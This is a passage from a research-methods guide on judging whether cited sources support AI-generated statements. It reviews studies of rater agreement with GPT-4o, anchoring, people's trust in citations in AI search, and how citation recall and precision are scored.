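The from-scratch raters chose "No Support" almost twice as often as GPT-4o, so they were stricter than the model, while the AIS raters were more lenient than experts. The direction of human raters' errors isn't predictable, so each project has to measure it for its own raters.

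An independent person judged from scratch 537 of the cases where GPT-4o and the NIST rater disagreed, about 15 per topic. This person agreed with GPT-4o more often.

| Independent judge's label matched | From scratch | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51% | 52% |
| NIST rater | 31% | 37% |
| Neither | 18% | 11% |

Some of the raters' mistakes were oversights. One rater chose "No Support" for a sentence stating that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and that the relationship was age-appropriate. The passage gave both ages and called the romance "perfectly age-appropriate". GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as confusing police with security specialists or ignoring the end of a sentence.

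The independent judge saw only items on which the rater and GPT-4o had disagreed, so the percentages exaggerate the difference between them. Where they agreed, the judge would have agreed with both or neither. The 20-point difference therefore applies only to the 44% of from-scratch items on which they disagreed, and comes to about nine points across all from-scratch items. There was also only one independent judge, who chose full support for about half of the disputed items and may have been generous, like GPT-4o.

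A second AI model, Llama 3.1 405B, also agreed with GPT-4o, with a kappa of 0.60 on the from-scratch disagreements. This is weak evidence that GPT-4o was right, since two language models may share tendencies. Both models labelled about half of the disputed items "Partial Support".

Thakur and colleagues conclude that AI judges can be a reliable alternative to human judges of support. Their evidence is stronger for ranking systems than for labelling individual sentences. The rankings from human and GPT-4o labels had a Kendall correlation above 0.79, so roughly nine out of ten pairs of systems came out in the same order. But the labels matched on 56% of individual items, which leaves a lot of doubt about any one sentence. That figure is also hard to interpret, because the study compares people with each other only on items where one of them had already disagreed with GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from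 2024, so a current model might do better.

### Better labels or anchoring

The rise from 56% to 72% could mean GPT-4o's labels helped raters notice text they would otherwise have missed. It could also mean *anchoring*, where people accept a suggested label they wouldn't have chosen themselves. No topic appeared in both conditions, so the 14 post-edited topics may also have been easier.

Raters changed 28% of GPT-4o's labels. They seem to have overruled it on glaring errors and deferred to it on close calls. Agreement rose most for partial support, while the share of items that GPT-4o labeled fully supported and the rater labeled unsupported hardly changed, from 5.9% to 6.3%. Deferring on close calls makes labels more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

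The changes that raters made don't look like clear improvements either. The independent judge reviewed them and favored GPT-4o's original label 52% of the time and the rater's new label 37%. By that judge's standard, the final labels would have been slightly better if the raters had kept all of GPT-4o's labels.

This still doesn't settle whether anchoring occurred, because a rater who is anchored to a wrong GPT-4o label accepts it, which counts as an agreement, and nobody re-judged the agreements. Other experiments give reason to worry. In one by Jain and colleagues, crowdworkers who saw an AI fact-checker's wrong verdict, along with its reasoning and evidence, did worse than unassisted workers.

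An evaluator can test for anchoring by giving the same items to two randomly chosen groups of raters and showing suggested labels to only one group. Some suggestions should be deliberately wrong, on items whose correct labels experts have already agreed on. If raters who see a wrong suggestion choose that label more often than raters who see none, they are anchoring. The evaluator can also measure how much correct suggestions improve accuracy and compare the two effects.

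Without such a test, it is safer for raters to record their own label before they see the model's. Disagreements can then go to another person who has seen neither label. That person should also receive a random sample of the agreements, mixed in with the disagreements so that they can't tell which is which.

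## Notice when people trust the citation instead of the source

A citation can sway a judgment, just as a suggested label can. A small number at the end of a sentence looks like evidence, and people may give an answer credit for it without opening the cited page.

To find out whether people trust a citation without regard to its source, some researchers vary the citations and ask participants how much they trust the answer. Others collect votes between pairs of answers and work out what the winning answers have in common. The participants in these studies are users and voters, and nobody asked them whether a source supports a statement.

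### Trust in answers with random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 Prolific participants each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to at most three sentences. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations with every answer and rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 10.

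In the "valid" condition, a program searched Google for pages relevant to the answer and cited the top result or the top five. In the "random" condition, the citations were web addresses the program had found for other people's questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its address only when they moved the mouse over it.

| Citations shown | Answers rated | Mean trust |
|---|---|---|
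| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Answers with citations scored significantly higher than answers without, and answers with five citations scored no higher than those with one. The gain was about 0.4 points, less than a fifth of the standard deviation of the ratings. Answers with citations also took slightly longer to appear because of the search, and we can't rule out that the wait affected the ratings.

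Ding and colleagues then ran a regression that adjusted for age, education and other traits. Having a citation raised an answer's score by 0.394 points, and 0.268 of that was lost if the citation was random, so an answer with a random citation should score 0.126 points higher than one with none.

Ding and colleagues claim more than this in their abstract, where they say that citations significantly increased trust, even when the citations were random. But they report no test of the 0.126 difference. Their published standard deviations and group sizes imply a standard error of about 0.11, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from −0.08 to 0.34. They directly compared random citations with none only for answers whose citations participants had checked. Those answers averaged 7.55, against 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference wasn't significant (p = 0.38).

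The real uncertainty is even larger, because the printed regression command treats the ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, although a trusting person probably gives high ratings throughout. If ratings from the same person correlate at 0.3, the standard errors should be nearly twice as large. The effect of having a citation would still be significant, but the penalty for random citations would not.

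There is another reason to doubt that penalty. A random citation looked exactly like a valid one until the participant hovered over it, and participants hovered on only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If they hovered on random citations about as often, and the whole penalty came from people who noticed the wrong address, those people would have needed to mark the answers down by about 2.7 points. The random-citation answers they checked scored only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Noticing one bad address could also have lowered a participant's trust in later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for that and found no significant change. Much of the 0.268-point penalty may reflect chance differences between the 87 people who got random citations and the 110 who got valid ones.

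So the abstract may be right simply because someone who doesn't hover can't tell a random citation from a valid one, and should trust both equally. The experiment doesn't show that people trust an answer even after seeing that its citation is irrelevant.

Ding and colleagues recorded when people hovered over a citation, which is weak evidence of checking because hovering showed only the page's address. People could also hover by accident, which is easier to do with five citation numbers in a row than with one. This may partly explain why 59 of the 101 people with five citations hovered at least once, compared with 24 of the 96 people with one.

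Participants hovered more on answers they trusted less. In the abstract, Ding and colleagues describe this as a decrease in trust when participants checked, but the data don't show which came first. They theorize that doubt leads people to check.

The valid citations had a weakness too, because they were pages that a search engine returned as relevant and nobody confirmed that they supported the answer. The experiment therefore compares related links with unrelated ones, and can't show how people react to a page that is on the right subject but lacks the fact in question. Raters see such pages far more often than completely unrelated ones.

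### Broken and irrelevant links in AI search

A much larger experiment used real answers from AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, recruited 4,927 US adults through Prolific, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read answers to the same nine searches, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and the wording of the answers never changed. The researchers assigned each person to one of six groups:

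- a plain AI answer;
- the same answer with clickable reference links;
- the same answer presented as an ordinary search result;
- the AI answer with an explanation of how AI search works;
- the AI answer with coloured highlights marking certain and uncertain statements;
- the AI answer with the percentage of users who supposedly found it helpful.

Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy each answer was, from 1 to 7. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five into a trust score. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

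The 785 people who saw reference links gave trust scores 0.091 points higher than people who saw plain AI answers, and their willingness to share was 0.121 points higher. Both effects are small, and they are less certain than the main analysis suggests because it doesn't account for each person rating nine answers. In a second test that does, Li and Aral shuffled people between groups at random 500 times and counted how often chance alone produced effects as large as the observed ones. The p-values were 0.030 for trust and 0.044 for sharing, so both effects are still statistically significant, but only narrowly.

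To see whether bad links mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven of the nine answers, with one link replaced. In five, the new link was broken, and in the other two it worked but led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the reference group saw the altered version of three answers, chosen at random. An altered link lowered the trust score by 0.021 and willingness to share by 0.008, but neither change was significant.

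Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". The evidence for broken links is fairly good, since the margin of error allows for a drop in trust of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what links add. The evidence for irrelevant links is much weaker, because the estimate comes from two answers and its margin of error runs from a drop of about 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12. Li and Aral replaced only one link per answer, so a participant who tried another could have found nothing wrong with it. No participant saw an answer with only bad links, so we don't know whether people would trust such an answer more than one with no links.

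Li and Aral came across a stronger example by accident. The answer they collected on government policies to fight inflation included higher government spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and it cited an article on how governments fight deflation. They left it out of the comparison between good and bad links because it had no good version, but they kept it in the main experiment. It was one of only three searches for which people who saw the answer with links trusted it significantly more than people who saw the same answer without them.

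Most participants probably didn't look at the sources for long. The reference group spent about six seconds more on each page than the group with plain answers, and made one extra click for every three answers. Li and Aral didn't record clicks on links separately, but even if all the extra clicks were on links, six seconds is hardly enough to check a web page. Participants didn't spend more time or click more often on answers with a bad link, so there is no sign that they noticed it.

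Links can make people trust an answer more without making them accept more wrong answers. In the trivia experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, participants who were offered links to relevant pages agreed with fewer wrong answers than participants who weren't. Even those who never opened a link on a question did about as well on wrong answers as participants who had no links. Neither Ding and colleagues nor Li and Aral measured whether participants could tell right answers from wrong ones, so the increase in trust they found isn't evidence that people made more mistakes.

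### Votes for answers with more citations

Citations can affect which of two answers people prefer, whether or not anyone mentions trust. For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes through a separate tab on Chatbot Arena. Visitors typed a question, received answers from two unnamed AI systems that could search the web, and voted for the answer they preferred. The researchers don't treat the winning answer as the correct one. In a check of 100 votes, three experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

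They analysed the votes with a *Bradley–Terry model*, which estimates how strong each AI system is from its wins and losses. The researchers added a term for the features of the answers:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + βd))

Here a and b are the strengths of the two systems, d is the rescaled difference between their answers on some feature, such as the number of citations, and β measures how closely that feature goes with winning. If β is 0, the feature makes no difference. For the number of citations, β was 0.209, so between two equally strong systems, an answer one unit ahead on citations would win about 55% of the time. For length, β was 0.334, which gives about 58%.

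Miroyan and colleagues then asked whether the citations had to be good. They took 780 conversations, downloaded the cited pages, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, split each answer into claims and label whether each claim's citation supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

| Citations labelled as | β | Win rate for one unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 0.285 | 57.1% |
| Irrelevant | 0.273 | 56.8% |
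| Contradicting | not significant | – |

The win rates come from putting each β into the formula for two equally strong systems. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones were. Miroyan and colleagues infer that users don't distinguish between the two. They also suggest, more cautiously, that the mere presence of citations may influence users, which is easier to defend.

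Supporting and irrelevant citations could have similar coefficients even if people ignore the citations and vote for thorough answers. A thorough answer makes more claims, so it has more citations of every kind. Voters like long answers, and Miroyan and colleagues don't mention controlling for length in this part of the analysis.

The "irrelevant" label also covers several kinds of problem. The instructions reserved it for claims that had nothing to do with the page, but the model had no label for partial support, so it had to give near misses some other label. When the researchers read some of the cases labeled irrelevant, they found loosely related sources, claims that differed subtly from the page, and connections the AI had made up. A voter who opened a loosely related page might reasonably have found it useful.

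The result for contradicting citations is the hardest to interpret, and it doesn't show that contradictions have no effect on an answer's chances of winning votes. Voters might not notice contradictions, or there may have been too few of them in 780 conversations to measure an effect.

Voters seemed to respond to where a citation led, or to something associated with it. After Miroyan and colleagues controlled for the number of citations, answers that cited technology sites, blogs and social media did slightly better, and answers that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. After reading some of the losing answers, they suggest that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too old for news. A voter could sensibly reject an answer for either reason without checking any of its claims.

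Miroyan and colleagues say these findings are all correlational. Unlike Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral, they didn't add or remove citations. The advantage of their study is that people asked questions they cared about and chose between answers from working products. The two kinds of study point the same way on whether citations improve how people receive an answer, but only weakly on whether the quality of the citations matters.

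### Researchers who preferred fewer citations

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern in two existing sets of researchers' votes between AI answers to scientific questions. SciArena has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, and ResearchQA has 169 by annotators with PhD-level training. Annotators in both sets had access to the cited sources.

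The table shows how an answer's chance of winning changed, in percentage points, when it was one standard deviation further ahead of its rival on a given feature.

| Feature | SciArena | ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| More citations | −3.5 | −6.5 |
| More diverse citations | +1.8 | +11.7 |
| More mismatched citations | – | −10.1 |
| Longer answer | −1.2 (not significant) | +21.4 |
| More content that the rival lacks | +4.2 | not significant |

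The researchers appear to have penalised what Search Arena voters rewarded. The statistics, the voters' expertise and their access to the sources could each explain the difference.

The statistics account for at least part of the difference. Hou and colleagues measured diversity with a formula that rises when an answer spreads its citations over more sources:

diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2. If it cites the same four papers twice each, it has eight citations but still scores 2. If it cites eight different papers, it scores 3.

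Because the analysis includes both citation count and diversity, the −3.5 applies when the number of citations rises and diversity stays the same, which mostly means citing the same papers again. An answer that cites new papers also gains on diversity, which offsets some or all of the penalty. Miroyan and colleagues did not measure diversity, so their 0.209 combines new sources with repeated ones. The researchers may have disliked repetition and clutter rather than citations as such, particularly because SciArena prints authors and years in the middle of sentences.

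Hou and colleagues also controlled for length, for content that only one answer contained, and for which AI systems wrote the answers. In SciArena, both systems worked from the same retrieved documents, so neither could win by finding better papers. These controls are better than those in Search Arena's analysis of supporting and irrelevant citations, but the result is still a correlation.

Expertise plausibly protects raters from trusting citations too readily, but its effect is harder to separate from other factors. A researcher may recognise a cited paper and know what it found, or know that it is the wrong paper to cite. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust more among people without a college degree and among people who didn't work in technology. This fits the idea that expertise protects people, but a degree isn't the same as knowing the subject. Expertise also doesn't remove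 every surface preference, since the ResearchQA annotators strongly favoured longer answers.

Access to the sources is the weakest explanation, because there is no record of whether the ResearchQA annotators opened them, and Search Arena voters also had web citations they could follow. The ResearchQA annotators did penalise mismatched citations, meaning numbers in the text with no entry in the reference list, or entries that the text never used. But anyone can spot those by comparing the text with the list, without checking whether the papers supported the claims.

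Analysing the Search Arena votes with the same measures and controls could settle the matter directly. If answers with more citations still won more often after controlling for diversity and length, the difference in findings would have to come from the voters, the questions or the way the citations looked.

Replacing the voters with AI models wouldn't avoid the problem. Hou and colleagues had four models choose between the same answers without access to the sources. In SciArena, one more unit of diversity raised an answer's chances by 5.2 to 7.5 points, several times the effect on people. In another test, the researchers damaged the reference list of one ResearchQA answer in each pair, and damage visible in the text had the largest effect. Shuffling the words in the titles or giving the wrong years made the models 5.9 to 20.1 points less likely to choose that answer. Attaching the wrong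 web address to each title lowered its chances by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, even though a user who clicked would land on the wrong paper.

### How much of this applies to trained raters

Ding and colleagues and Li and Aral measured trust among paid participants standing in for users. Miroyan and colleagues and Hou and colleagues studied votes for the better answer. None of these studies tested trained raters who had a source in front of them and were asked directly whether it supported a statement, so we don't know whether a citation makes a trained rater more likely to call an unsupported statement supported.

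The effect is probably smaller for raters judging support, because they have to read a source, and people in the trust experiments mostly didn't look at the sources. Raters are also asked whether two texts match, whereas voters can choose an answer for its tone, length or layout and still be following instructions.

But the effect could still occur in a weaker form. A rater with a long document might skim it, recognise the subject and assume the fact is in there somewhere because someone cited it. A famous publisher's name might make this more likely. The AIS raters were lenient when a source was vague, possibly because they trusted the citation, but the study wasn't designed to test this. The TREC 2024 raters were stricter than GPT-4o, so raters aren't always lenient.

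If trained raters do share such a bias, it would matter most when comparing a system that cites heavily with one that cites little.

An evaluator could run a simple experiment to test whether raters trust the citation instead of the source. Two randomly chosen groups of raters would judge the same statements against the same passages. One group would see the passage alone, and the other would also see the publisher's name, the citation mark and the rest of the reference list. If the second group accepted more of the statements that experts had already found unsupported, the added citation details would be affecting the labels. The batch would need many unsupported statements, which the evaluator can create by deliberately pairing statements with passages that don't support them.

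### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most obvious remedy is to show the passage instead of a link. Earlier experiments partly support this. Crowdworkers judged claims better when they had Wikipedia paragraphs on the screen, while most people who were offered links didn't open them. But those were separate experiments with different claims and questions. None gave one group a passage and another a link to the same page, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

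Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, came closer to testing it. Twenty-one crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test compared pairs of answers and chose the one they trusted more. One answer in each pair was better by design: it drew on relevant passages, while its rival either came from an AI model's memory with no sources or covered only one aspect of the topic. The workers then saw the same pair again with an explanation of each answer. Depending on the question, the explanation was:

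- a list of the passages behind the answer;
- links from each statement to its passage;
- a note on whether the answer covered the whole topic.

The workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. Links from statements to passages moved workers from the worse answer to the better one in 27 comparisons, lists of passages did so in 23 and notes on coverage in 19. These differences are too small to rank the three types of explanation, particularly because each type came with its own set of questions.

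The improvement is large, but it isn't clear what caused it. The worse answer carried a notice that revealed its weakness, such as having "no traceable origin", so workers could follow the notice without reading any of the passages. One worker preferred an answer because its "quoted sources look authoritative", which sounds a lot like the problem the explanations should solve. In the comparisons that used lists of passages or links to them, only the better answer had sources, so a worker who simply trusted citations would have scored well.

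Łajewska and Balog did show that honest disclosure changes people's choices. A system should disclose when it detects that it has no source for an answer. To test whether showing the passage helps people catch bad citations, an experiment would need to include some answers whose passages don't support them, without warning the reader.

Some workers also considered sources irrelevant when the question was a matter of opinion. That is reasonable, and it suggests that trust ratings collected on a mix of factual and subjective questions will understate how much sources matter for facts.

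Li and Aral's experiment also tested highlighting uncertain statements, with less encouraging results. Green highlights marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content, and orange ones marked those for which it had found different content or none. Highlights lowered trust by 0.157 points on average, which was more than links raised it. Trust was a further 0.338 points lower when only the orange highlights appeared than when both colours did.

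But participants also spent about five seconds less on each page when it had highlights, so they trusted the answers less and examined them less. The experiment didn't measure whether they became more suspicious of false statements in particular. A tool that lowers trust in everything would make people reject more statements, both true and false. The explanation of how AI search works had no effect on average.

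### Remedies that rest on reasoning

Evaluators can hide the citation marks when they ask people which answer is better. Miroyan and colleagues did this, explicitly to avoid biasing the votes, when they compared the same Gemini model with and without search on the general part of Chatbot Arena. Voters preferred the version with search 143 times and the version without it 156 times, with 245 ties. No second group of voters saw the marks, so this near-even split doesn't show that hiding them made any difference.

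The missing comparison would be simple to run. Two groups would vote on the same pairs of answers, but only one would see the citations. Detecting a change of five percentage points in how often the answer with more citations wins would take about 1,600 votes per group. For the group that doesn't see citations, the evaluator would also have to remove the reference lists and decide what to do with phrases like "according to the World Health Organization", which serve as citations too.

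The drawback of hiding citation marks is that users may have good reason to prefer an answer they can check. Hiding them makes sense when raters vote on the content and separately judge whether the citations support it. If the aim is to learn which complete product people prefer, the citations should stay visible, but the result won't measure how good they are.

For support judgments, the model instruction already has raters mark the supporting words in the source when they choose "all", so a rater who assumes the fact is in there somewhere has to find it. The marks also let a second person check the label in a few seconds. No study here has measured whether marking reduces wrong labels, and it adds some time to every supported statement. Radevski and colleagues found that people checked faster and more accurately when a model marked the sentences for them, but in that case the model did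 the searching, while here the rater has to do it. A hurried rater could also mark any sentence that shares a few words with the statement, so the marks need occasional auditing.

For preference votes, Hou and colleagues recommend clear written criteria for judging citations and tools that show the key passages from each source. They argue that instructions for these votes rarely specify what annotators should look at, so even experts are free to judge citations by appearance. They didn't try either idea.

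Logging whether raters opened the source takes little effort and can show how rarely they check it. Ding and colleagues found from their log that participants looked at the addresses for only one cited answer in ten. But logs can also count actions that aren't checks. Theirs counted even a passing mouse, and Li and Aral's click counts included the clicks participants made to fill in their ratings. It is better to record when the source appeared, how long it stayed on the screen and how far the rater scrolled, separately from everything else on the page.

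Even a good log can't prove that a rater read the text, and none of these studies tested whether raters are more careful when they know they are being logged. A log is more useful for finding labels that the rater can't have checked properly. If a rater calls a statement fully supported four seconds after opening a 2,000-word article, or without opening it at all, another rater should judge the item. When the passage is already on the screen, there is no opening to record, so the check has to rely on how long the rater took to answer.

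It is best not to show raters pre-filled labels, like the GPT-4o labels that some TREC raters saw, until they have recorded a verdict. The same goes for an automatic tick or a "verified" badge beside a citation, because it works as a suggested label for a rater in a hurry.

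## Turn the labels into scores and correct for missed errors

Evaluators usually want to combine the labels into one score for each system, such as the share of its statements that the source documents support. The same system can look good or bad depending on how the score is calculated. Every method also carries the raters' mistakes into the score. Evaluators can estimate how often raters make mistakes by adding test items whose correct labels they already know.

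### Combine the raters' labels

When several people judge the same item, the usual rule is to take the majority judgment, as Rashkin et al. and Muller et al. did. An odd number of raters always produces a majority on a yes/no question, but other steps in the procedure can still leave an item without one.

If one of five raters flags an item, the other four can split two to two. The evaluator can ask one more person or report the item as undecided, but shouldn't settle ties in the system's favour. With three labels, five raters might also tie, with two choosing full support, one partial support and two no support. The simplest solution is to count the labels as votes on the yes/no question behind the score. If the score counts only fully supported statements, two of the five raters said yes, so the statement fails.

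The two stages of AIS can also leave too few votes on whether an answer is supported. Suppose three of five raters can tell what an answer means, and two of those three find it supported. The answer passes by a majority of those who saw the source, although only two of the five raters approved it. Evaluators should write down their rule for such cases before anyone sees the results.

### The AIS percentage and its denominator

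The AIS percentage is the number of answers that most raters found supported, divided by the number that most raters found interpretable. Rashkin and colleagues removed flagged items first and reported them separately.

Their results on QReCC, a dataset of questions asked in conversation, show how much the choice of denominator affects the scores. They tested versions of T5, a Google language model, on 200 questions. Some versions had extra training on QReCC, and some could see a document containing the answer. The last column below is the product of the other two, which is the share of all unflagged answers that were both interpretable and supported.

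| Answers from | Interpretable | Supported, of interpretable | Supported, of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, no extra training, with document | 43.0% | 82.6% | 36% |
| Small model, extra training, no document | 57.8% | 25.2% | 15% |
| Small model, extra training, with document | 99.0% | 87.9% | 87% |
| The dataset's own reference answers | 99.0% | 87.8% | 87% |

The small model without the document has an AIS percentage of 25.2%, but this counts only the 57.8% of its answers that were interpretable. About 15% of all its answers passed both stages, so 25.2% would be much too high as an estimate of the share of good answers.

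The first and third rows are an even better warning. Their AIS percentages are 82.6% and 87.9%, and the difference isn't statistically significant. But the model in the first row produced a supported answer about a third of the time, compared with almost 90% of the time for the model in the third row. The AIS percentage leaves out the first model's main fault, which was that most of its answers made no sense to the raters.

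Muller and colleagues also use "AIS" for a different score, the share of answers with a supporting passage. That share depends on whether only the top-ranked passage counts or any passage does, so an AIS percentage means little unless the report states what it is a percentage of.

A perfect score may also be the wrong target. On Wizard of Wikipedia, another conversation dataset, Rashkin and colleagues found that the source supported only 15.6% of the interpretable reference answers. The source was a single Wikipedia sentence, and the people who wrote the answers were probably chatting as well as passing on facts. For news summaries, the source supported 54.1% of the interpretable references. Scoring the reference answers along with the system's answers shows whether a low score is unusual for the task.

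### Citation recall and citation precision

The AIS percentage treats an answer and its source as a single pair. An answer with several citations can fail by leaving statements unsupported or by citing pages that don't help, and it takes two scores to separate these. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, define them as follows:

citation recall = fully supported statements / statements that need support

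citation precision = (F + P) / N

Every statement about the outside world needs support, even an obvious one like "The Pope is Catholic". Questions to the user and remarks about the system itself don't need it. For recall, a rater considers all of a statement's citations together.

For precision, N is the number of citations in the answer and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number of partly supporting citations that earn credit, which they do only if the statement's citations together support all of it and none does so alone. For example, a sentence might claim that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, and cite one page for each benefit. Neither page supports the whole sentence, but the two together do, so both citations count toward P.

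These scores require raters to label each citation separately and then judge whether each statement's citations together support all of it. The table uses an invented answer with five statements and six citations. The last column follows TREC's rule of judging only the first or highest-ranked citation for each sentence.

| Statement | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations credited | TREC weight |
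|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One full | Yes | 1 of 1 | 1 |
| 2 | One full, one irrelevant | Yes | 1 of 2 | 1 or 0 |
| 3 | One partial | No | 0 of 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Two partial, full together | Yes | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | None | No | – | 0 |

Recall is 3/5, or 60%, because the citations fully support statements 1, 2 and 4. Precision is 4/6, or 67%. The irrelevant citation doesn't count, and neither does the partial one for statement 3, because part of that statement still has no support.

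Upadhyay and colleagues calculate weighted versions of both scores for TREC. Full support is worth 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. Weighted recall is the total divided by the number of sentences, and weighted precision is the total divided by the number of judged citations. If the good citation for statement 2 comes first, the total is 3, so weighted recall is 3/5 (60%) and weighted precision is 3/4 (75%). Swapping the two citations so that the irrelevant one comes first lowers the total to 2, weighted recall to 40% and weighted precision to 50%.

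It is a coincidence that both rules give 60%. Liu and colleagues give statement 4 full credit and statement 3 none, while TREC gives each half. In TREC 2024's from-scratch judgments, half credit raised the score from 41%, the rate of full support, to a weighted average of 53%.

TREC's weighted precision and weighted recall also overlap. If at most one citation is judged per sentence, an answer's weighted recall is its weighted precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have a citation, so the two scores are equal only when every sentence has one.

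Under the rule from Liu and colleagues, a citation that partly supports a statement counts as a mistake if another citation fully supports it, even though a reader might welcome a second source. In one of their examples, all three statements have full support, but only three of the eight citations earn credit, so precision is 37.5%.

Raters may also disagree about what "partial" means when a statement has to be inferred from two pages together. For example, one page might give George Harrison's date of birth and another his album's release date. Neither page mentions his age, so a strict rater could label both "no support". If the citations for statement 4 were labelled this way, precision would fall from 4/6 to 2/6 while recall stayed at 3/5. The instructions should tell raters to choose "partial" when a page supplies a necessary step in the inference.

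### Answers without citations, and averages

An answer with no citations has a recall of zero, but its precision is undefined (0/0). The evaluator can leave the answer out of the average precision, or count its precision as 0 or 1. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, chose 1 for a similar score. They had seven AI systems write Chinese legal research reports on 72 tasks. An automated pipeline scored each citation on whether the legal source exists, whether the report describes it faithfully and whether it supports the claim. A report's "Trust" score is the average over its citations, or a perfect 1 if it cites no laws or cases.

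Farui, a legal AI product, had the highest Trust score, at 0.91, but the lowest score for supplying legal evidence, at 0.03 out of 1. The other six systems scored between 0.19 and 0.40 on evidence. Li and colleagues discuss this problem and multiply Trust by the combined scores for coverage and evidence, which puts Farui last overall. For human support labels, it is simpler to exclude answers without citations from precision, report how many there were, and always show recall beside precision.

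Another choice is whether to average precision over answers or calculate it over all citations together. Suppose one answer has a single citation, which is good, and another has nine, of which three are good. The average of the two answers' precisions is 67%, which describes a typical answer. Only four of the ten citations are good, so precision over all citations is 40%, which describes a typical citation. A system that cites heavily when it is unsure will look better when precision is averaged over answers.

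### The 2023 audit of AI search engines

Liu and colleagues used their scores to audit four commercial products: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. They collected answers to 1,450 queries in February and March 2023. The queries came from 12 sets, which included real Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam.

Thirty-four Mechanical Turk workers rated the answers after a qualification test with personal feedback. They took about four minutes to rate an answer with citations. Most answers had only one rater, but a sample of 250 had three, and pairs of raters agreed more than 82% of the time on every question.

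Before judging support, the raters saw each answer without its citations and scored how helpful and informative it was, from 1 to 5.

| Product | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

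On average, about half of the sentences had full support, and a quarter of the citations didn't support their sentences. Without YouChat, the first figure rises to 65%. Recall also varied with the type of question, averaging 63.4% on Google searches with a short factual answer and 44.3% on the exam questions. All of these products are from early 2023, so the figures are not a guide to current ones.

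Liu and colleagues also combine the two scores into a *citation F1*, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Reporting only the F1 can hide differences between systems. Bing Chat and perplexity.ai had almost the same F1, 70.9% and 70.6%, although Bing Chat's citations were much more accurate and perplexity.ai supported more of its sentences.

Citation precision and perceived usefulness have a correlation of −0.96, which Liu and colleagues describe as a sign that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations. But the correlation comes from only four data points, the products' averages in the table. With so few points, two unrelated measures would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The correlation between citation recall and usefulness is −0.53, and one at least that strong would occur by chance about half the time.

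In the full tables of Liu and colleagues' preprint, the relationship reverses when we compare questions instead of products. Across the 12 query sets, average precision and average usefulness have a correlation of about +0.74. The correlation is also positive within each of the four products, from about 0.25 for Bing Chat to 0.77 for perplexity.ai. This is probably because some questions have a direct answer on the web, which makes it easy to write something useful and cite it correctly.

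So the audit shows that the product with the most accurate citations had the lowest usefulness ratings, not that a given product's more useful answers have worse citations. Liu and colleagues give a plausible explanation: Bing Chat often copied sentences from web pages, and copied sentences have support even when they don't answer the question. Asked whether cooperation or competition guides the evolution of society, Bing Chat gave two well-supported statements about biological evolution. Liu and colleagues add in the preprint that they see no fundamental conflict between useful answers and good citations.

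### Human labels from TREC 2025

TREC 2025 provides newer human labels, though for research systems rather than commercial products. NIST raters judged more than 50 submissions on 17 topics. The best submission had a weighted recall of 0.84, about half scored above 0.4, and a few scored below 0.1. These figures aren't comparable with those from 2023 because the questions, the sources and the scoring rule changed.

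A high support score alone isn't a good enough reason to choose a system, because well-supported answers can leave out most of the needed facts. The answers from the submission with the best support score contained only 6% of the facts that an answer to each question needed, the lowest share among the 20 submissions that NIST raters checked for content. The submission's name, "no-llm-refined", suggests that it copied passages instead of having a language model write the answers. The submission with the highest share of needed facts, 39%, had a weighted recall of only 0.36. But there isn't always a trade-off between support and content, since some submissions had few of the needed facts and very poor support.

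Upadhyay and colleagues also had GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judge support. It ranked the submissions much as the NIST raters did, and the researchers call it a reliable surrogate at that level. But its scores were considerably higher. For the 20 submissions that the NIST raters scored highest, the model's weighted recall was 4 to 31 points higher than theirs, and 12 points higher on average. Either set of labels could be used to tell which system was better, but they give quite different estimates of the share of sentences that had support, and comparing the two judges can't settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

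### Plant mismatches to measure what raters miss

*Seeded mismatches* can also show how many errors raters miss. To make them, the evaluator takes statements that experts agree are supported by their sources and swaps in different sources that don't support them. The evaluator then mixes these test items with the real ones without telling raters which are which. The raters' *catch rate* is the share of mismatches they reject.

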